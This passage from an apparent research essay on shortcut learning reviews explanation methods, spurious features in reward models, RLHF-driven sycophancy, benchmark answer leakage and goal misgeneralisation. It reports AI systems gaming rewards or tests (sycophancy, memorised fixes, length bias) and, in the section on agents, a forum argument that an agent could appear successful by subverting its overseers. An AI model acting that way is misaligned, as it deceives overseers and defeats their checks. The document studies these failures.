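The researchers then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who had not, the spurious model's median rating was 4 without explanations. It was 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a user-defined concept. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had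 been warned, only people using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV can test only concepts that someone supplies, and it did not reliably detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known signals, where perfect heatmaps scored 1. They instead trained 100 networks that used a planted signal and 100 that didn't, and had a classifier predict from an explanation which kind of network it came from. Given heatmaps from networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. It did well even on images without the signal, as long as they came from the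 class associated with the signal.

So explanations can contain information that people don't notice about a shortcut. This weakens the claim that explanations are uninformative, but it doesn't help much with unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as using or not using that signal. The noise in their toy example is also not relevant to the study with 200 people, because that study didn't depend on a similarity measure.

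A more recent paper, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), reports more encouraging results from a pipeline that looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations. The researchers planted five spurious sounds, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The pipeline clearly named three of the four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Five planted sounds are too few to estimate how often the pipeline would miss a shortcut in ordinary recordings.

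### Testing a named suspect with OSCAR

If a developer already suspects that a feature is a shortcut, heatmaps can support a statistical test. Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one being examined, one that predicts the suspected attribute (such as gender), and one trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. For each network, OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce a single list of ranks.

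OSCAR uses linear regression to predict the examined network's ranks from the balanced network's and keeps the residuals. It does the same for the attribute network, then correlates the two sets of residuals. A high correlation means that the examined network and the attribute network rank regions similarly, beyond what the task would explain. To get a p-value, the method shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as strong.

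For the most biased ResNet-50 networks, the correlation was 0.96 on CelebA and 0.91 on chest X-rays where the suspected attribute was the patient's sex. It fell as the researchers added training examples that broke the association, to roughly zero on the X-rays and below zero on CelebA. A measure of reliance should fall in this way, but the AUC for decoding gender did not.

The method also shows which regions produced the correlation. On CelebA, these were mostly in the lower face. Turning down those regions inside the network and turning up task-related ones raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly rearranged maps left it at about 21% on average. This is good evidence that the network used those regions. On the X-rays, the same step raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and slightly lowered it for another network. Achara and colleagues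 suggest that signs of sex are spread across the whole image and that fluid around the lungs has no fixed position.

OSCAR requires a label for the suspected attribute on every training image, roughly aligned images, and enough counterexamples to train the balanced network. On CelebA, these counterexamples included 1,374 images of blond men. A developer with that many images of blond men could test the original network on them and see the shortcut in its errors. OSCAR also locates the shortcut, so it complements new data more than it replaces them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps how shortcuts vary across images without retraining the model, but it also starts from known sensitive attributes.

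### From a candidate to a fault

Inspection can therefore reveal candidate features that no error would have pointed to, and interventions inside the network can sometimes show that the network uses them. But inspection can't establish that a feature is spurious, which Adebayo and colleagues say takes domain expertise. The pooled training data of CMNIST and MCOLOR are indistinguishable, so ordinary training should produce the same kinds of weights and heatmaps on both, even though colour is a shortcut only on CMNIST.

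A developer also can't tell from the weights how much harm a shortcut will do. The coefficient of 0.598 for colour stays the same wherever people use the digit model, but the model's accuracy depends on how often colour still matches the label there. To measure the harm, the developer needs data from the place of use, or at least edited examples. Inspection helps the developer choose what to collect or edit, as it did with the firemen and the bird feeders.

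## How far does the argument extend beyond classifiers?

The argument applies when a system is scored, a feature raises that score on the training distribution, and the test data have the same association. Systems other than image classifiers can meet these conditions, and the table gives four cases.

| Case | Label | Possible shortcut | Held-out data | Missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
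| Reward model | The response a rater preferred | Length, format or agreement with the user | More choices by similar raters | A better response without the feature, correctly preferred |
| Coding benchmark | Whether the code passes the tests | Remembering the published fix | Public problems the model may have seen | A similar problem with no published fix |
| Game-playing agent | Reward for reaching a coin | Running to the end of the level | New levels with the coin in the same place | A level with the coin elsewhere |
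| Traffic classifier | The application or malware behind the traffic | Network addresses and ports | Other traffic from the same recordings | The same application at a different address |

### Reward models trained on human choices

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give each response y a score r(y) so that σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) predicts the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the chatbot, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores.

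Training a reward model is a classification problem, so the argument applies directly. If raters choose long or agreeable responses more often than quality explains, a reward model that does the same will predict held-out choices better.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculate how much weight a spurious feature gets. They analyse direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Let c be the difference in quality between the preferred and the rejected response, and s the difference in length. With one feature of each kind and small weights, their solution makes the weight on length proportional to

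E[s] − (E[cs]/E[c²])·E[c].

The first term is how much longer preferred responses are on average, and the second is how much longer they would be just because length is associated with quality. The terms cancel if raters' choices depend only on quality and the model can measure quality fully. Otherwise length adds information about the label, as the argument's first premise requires, and the model gives it some weight. Moya and colleagues also show that collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove the error that appears when the association changes.

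Real comparisons contain many counterexamples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of four reward models. When only one of the two responses had a structured format, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Always choosing the structured response would therefore give the wrong label in about a third of the comparisons where only one response was structured. A developer who split a model's errors by format and label could see its reliance on format. As with the noisy digits, dropping the feature would not necessarily lower the error.

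The researchers also tested the reward models on edited pairs. GPT-4o rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models' preferences differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The difference was smallest for structured formats, at about 15%, because people liked them too. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

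Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify slight patterns in their training data. The edited pairs are weak evidence for this, because the measure counts only which version scores higher. If the two versions differed only in jargon, a model that gave jargon the small weight justified by a 54.4% rate would still score the jargon version higher every time. The pairs are better evidence that the models rely on features that people don't value when nothing else changes.

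When the researchers trained the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, disagreement fell to 32.5%. The average score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same, so a developer who compared only those scores would have had no reason to prefer the repaired models.

It is debatable whether response length is spurious at all. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes length bias partly to the information a response contains, and notes that attempts to remove the bias often overcorrect. It therefore aims only to stop length from affecting the reward when the correctness of the answer is held fixed.

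Finding the features to test also takes prior knowledge. The method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) benefits from knowing the specific shortcuts beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the automated search from UNMASK to preference data and found interpretable associations, though reward models may not use these associations.

### A policy that produces its own shifted data

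An X-ray classifier is exposed to a new distribution when someone uses it at a new hospital, but a reward model is exposed to one as soon as developers optimise a policy against it, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the raters compared. The premise that the test data follow the training distribution can therefore hold when developers evaluate the reward model and fail during the next stage of training.

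Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimisation changes how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If 20% of a model's responses agree with the false belief and each scores one point higher than a correction, that share rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 2. If agreement scored one point lower, the share would fall to about 8% with β = 1.

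To see which case is more common, they built prompts from factual questions by adding either a user's wrong guess or an unfounded challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then drew N responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

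The prompts had been sorted using responses from a different model, so the split predicted behaviour on new responses. A reward model can therefore score truthful responses higher on most prompts and still make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority of them.

More held-out comparisons from the same raters wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception may choose the agreeing response because it seems correct. The label is then wrong, as it was for the landbirds that annotators mislabelled because of the water behind them.

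Optimisation can exploit a reward's bias towards either shorter or longer responses. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reward that favoured short responses. Training policies on it without correction made their responses 35.2% shorter. With the strongest correction, responses became 33.6% longer, and two weaker corrections changed length by −4.2% and +12.8%. Length alone did not make responses more correct. In all four runs, held-out accuracy peaked during training and then fell.

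Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on response length. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text). Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but accuracy on the open questions of TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

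Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels in the runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confidence. That may be part of the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that the small rise in confidence caused the large loss of accuracy. Shorter responses could have reduced accuracy in some other way.

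They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of audit responses can reliably distinguish a removed bias from a relocated one, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. To prove this, they construct four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and audit data. After optimisation, two policies improve, but one of them also picks up another bias. The third picks up another bias without improving, and the fourth gets worse without picking one up.

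This proves only that such cases exist in a simplified setting, so audits may still be informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues show that auditors can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other biases on the optimised policies' own responses, but this works only for biases on the auditors' list.

A re-evaluation of a published length correction shows how an audit can mislead. On one set of prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before. A policy is rewarded for choosing between possible responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more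 for optimisation.

### Answers that leaked into training

A benchmark measures memory as well as skill if a model has seen the answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of programming problems by skill and remembers the published fixes for 20%, and the two are independent. It will score 68% on the benchmark, since it fails only on problems it can neither solve nor remember, but it would score 60% on new problems. A developer who reads its failures will see only ordinary gaps in skill, because none of them are on problems it remembers.

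Some of the test problems here are also in the training data, so the test data match the training data more closely than the argument requires. Remembering a fix also adds information about the answer. The first two premises therefore hold, although not all of the test problems are held out.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug and the code before the fix, and its solution must pass tests the model can't see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

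They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. So reading the failures revealed a problem with the benchmark rather than with the models.

The evidence of leakage came from GPT-5.2's successes. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had been added to the project around a certain version. On a fair problem, a solution from memory and one from skill can look the same. But when almost no solution written from the description alone would pass the tests, a pass is reason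 to suspect that the model used memory.

The 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If skill alone solved none of them, the highest score it could produce would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so further gains would have been increasingly hard to interpret.

OpenAI then looked for leakage directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the correct fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact details of some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, and a second check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points leakage added to any model's score.

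OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probes found fewer and milder cases of leakage there. But a benchmark with less leakage can still have unreliable tests. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

### Agents whose proxy always matches the goal

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues studied agents trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agents could still get past obstacles but used their skills for something other than the intended goal.

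In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the end require the same actions and earn the same reward. This is the redundant case, like a digit's shape and colour when both always match the label. A developer can't tell which goal an agent learned by testing it on new levels with the coin at the end, however many they use. An agent that fails on such a level will have fallen or hit an enemy, which could happen with either goal.

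A similar problem could arise with language-model agents. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about Moya and colleagues' work, considers an agent that has learned to appear successful. In training, the best way to appear successful is usually to act helpfully and honestly. Once the agent is capable and free enough to subvert its overseers, it could appear successful by acting badly instead. Held-out tasks without such opportunities would contain no cases where bad behavior makes the agent appear more successful.

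Moya and colleagues propose training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses or actions that differ in the spurious feature. Ties vary that feature without giving either version an advantage, which pulls the feature's weight towards zero. In their experiments with language models, this reduced reliance on spurious features without lowering accuracy on the training distribution. But whoever creates a tie has to know which feature to vary and that the two options are equally good. That may be difficult for actions that only a more capable agent could take.

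The forum post supports its claim about subverting oversight with argument rather than experiment, but there is some evidence from existing agents. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training appeared to work on prompts like those in the training, while misaligned behaviour persisted on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only on prompts like the training ones could have concluded that the problem was solved.

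### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators use classifiers to identify which application or malware produced a stream of traffic. Encryption hides the content, so the classifiers rely on visible features such as packet sizes, timing and addresses. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 19 public datasets and tested two classifiers on six of them. They split each dataset randomly into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. An address that one application used during recording can therefore predict the label in all three parts.

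The researchers replaced the addresses and ports with random ones, but kept them consistent within each connection. The table gives test accuracy for NetMamba, a pretrained neural network.

| Dataset | All fields | Random addresses and ports | Random server names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 78.2% | 89.8% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
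| Ransomware | 39.1% | 25.5% | 41.4% |

Addresses and ports clearly raised accuracy on ISCXVPN2016 and Ransomware. Wang and colleagues write that removing either addresses and ports or server names consistently lowered accuracy, but their results don't support this for server names. Randomising server names raised accuracy on two of the four datasets in the table and made almost no difference on USTC-TFC2016.

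The small drop on USTC-TFC2016 also doesn't prove that the original classifier ignored addresses. The experimental setup suggests that the researchers retrained the classifiers on the altered traffic. If so, the result shows only that other fields could replace the addresses. All these accuracies are for traffic from the same datasets, so they don't measure how much worse the classifier would do on another network.

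Wang and colleagues look for suspicious fields without using a classifier's errors. They rank every field by how much information it gives about the label, adjusted for chance, and a person then decides which of the top fields are spurious. They reason that a shortcut must be associated with the label and should therefore rank highly. The ranking narrows the search, but it can miss shortcuts that are only weakly associated with the label or are informative only in combination with other fields.

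Data from different networks helps researchers decide which fields are spurious. Wang and colleagues compared the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of TCP window size, which states how much data a computer is ready to receive, differed greatly between the two networks, scoring 2.36 on their measure of difference, compared with 0.06 for packet length. A classifier that relied on window size might therefore fail when the connection changed.

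They don't recommend removing such fields everywhere. On an industrial network with fixed addresses, an address may remain a useful clue as long as people use the classifier. Server names may be a valid way to identify ordinary applications but a poor way to detect malware, because its makers can change the names.

### Where the argument weakens

A broad set of tests is more likely to include examples on which a shortcut fails. For example, the length penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but the open questions revealed a large loss. But breadth alone isn't enough, since a thousand more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not reveal the shortcut. Averaging over many tests can also hide a few failures on the examples that would.

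Language models can also produce text that reveals how they reached an answer. GPT-5.2's output included the software version in which a parameter had appeared, whereas a bird classifier outputs only "waterbird". To use this evidence, developers have to read correct outputs as well as incorrect ones, as in Husain and Shankar's routine. But written reasoning can't rule out a shortcut, because a model may use a memorized answer without the text showing it.

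After deployment, users can supply the counterexamples that the original data lacked. If a policy starts to give long, empty answers, raters can give them low scores, and developers can train the next reward model on those scores. Reward models may benefit from this more than many classifiers do, because the optimised policy produces the examples that exploit their weaknesses.

This helps only if the new labels don't reward the same shortcut. Users who like being agreed with will reward agreement again. Shapira and colleagues mention OpenAI's public accounts, which attributed a decline in a model's behaviour to overweighting short-term preference signals. Lamparth and colleagues say each round of correction can move a bias to another feature, which developers then have to find in the next round. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough reported evidence to rule this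 out.
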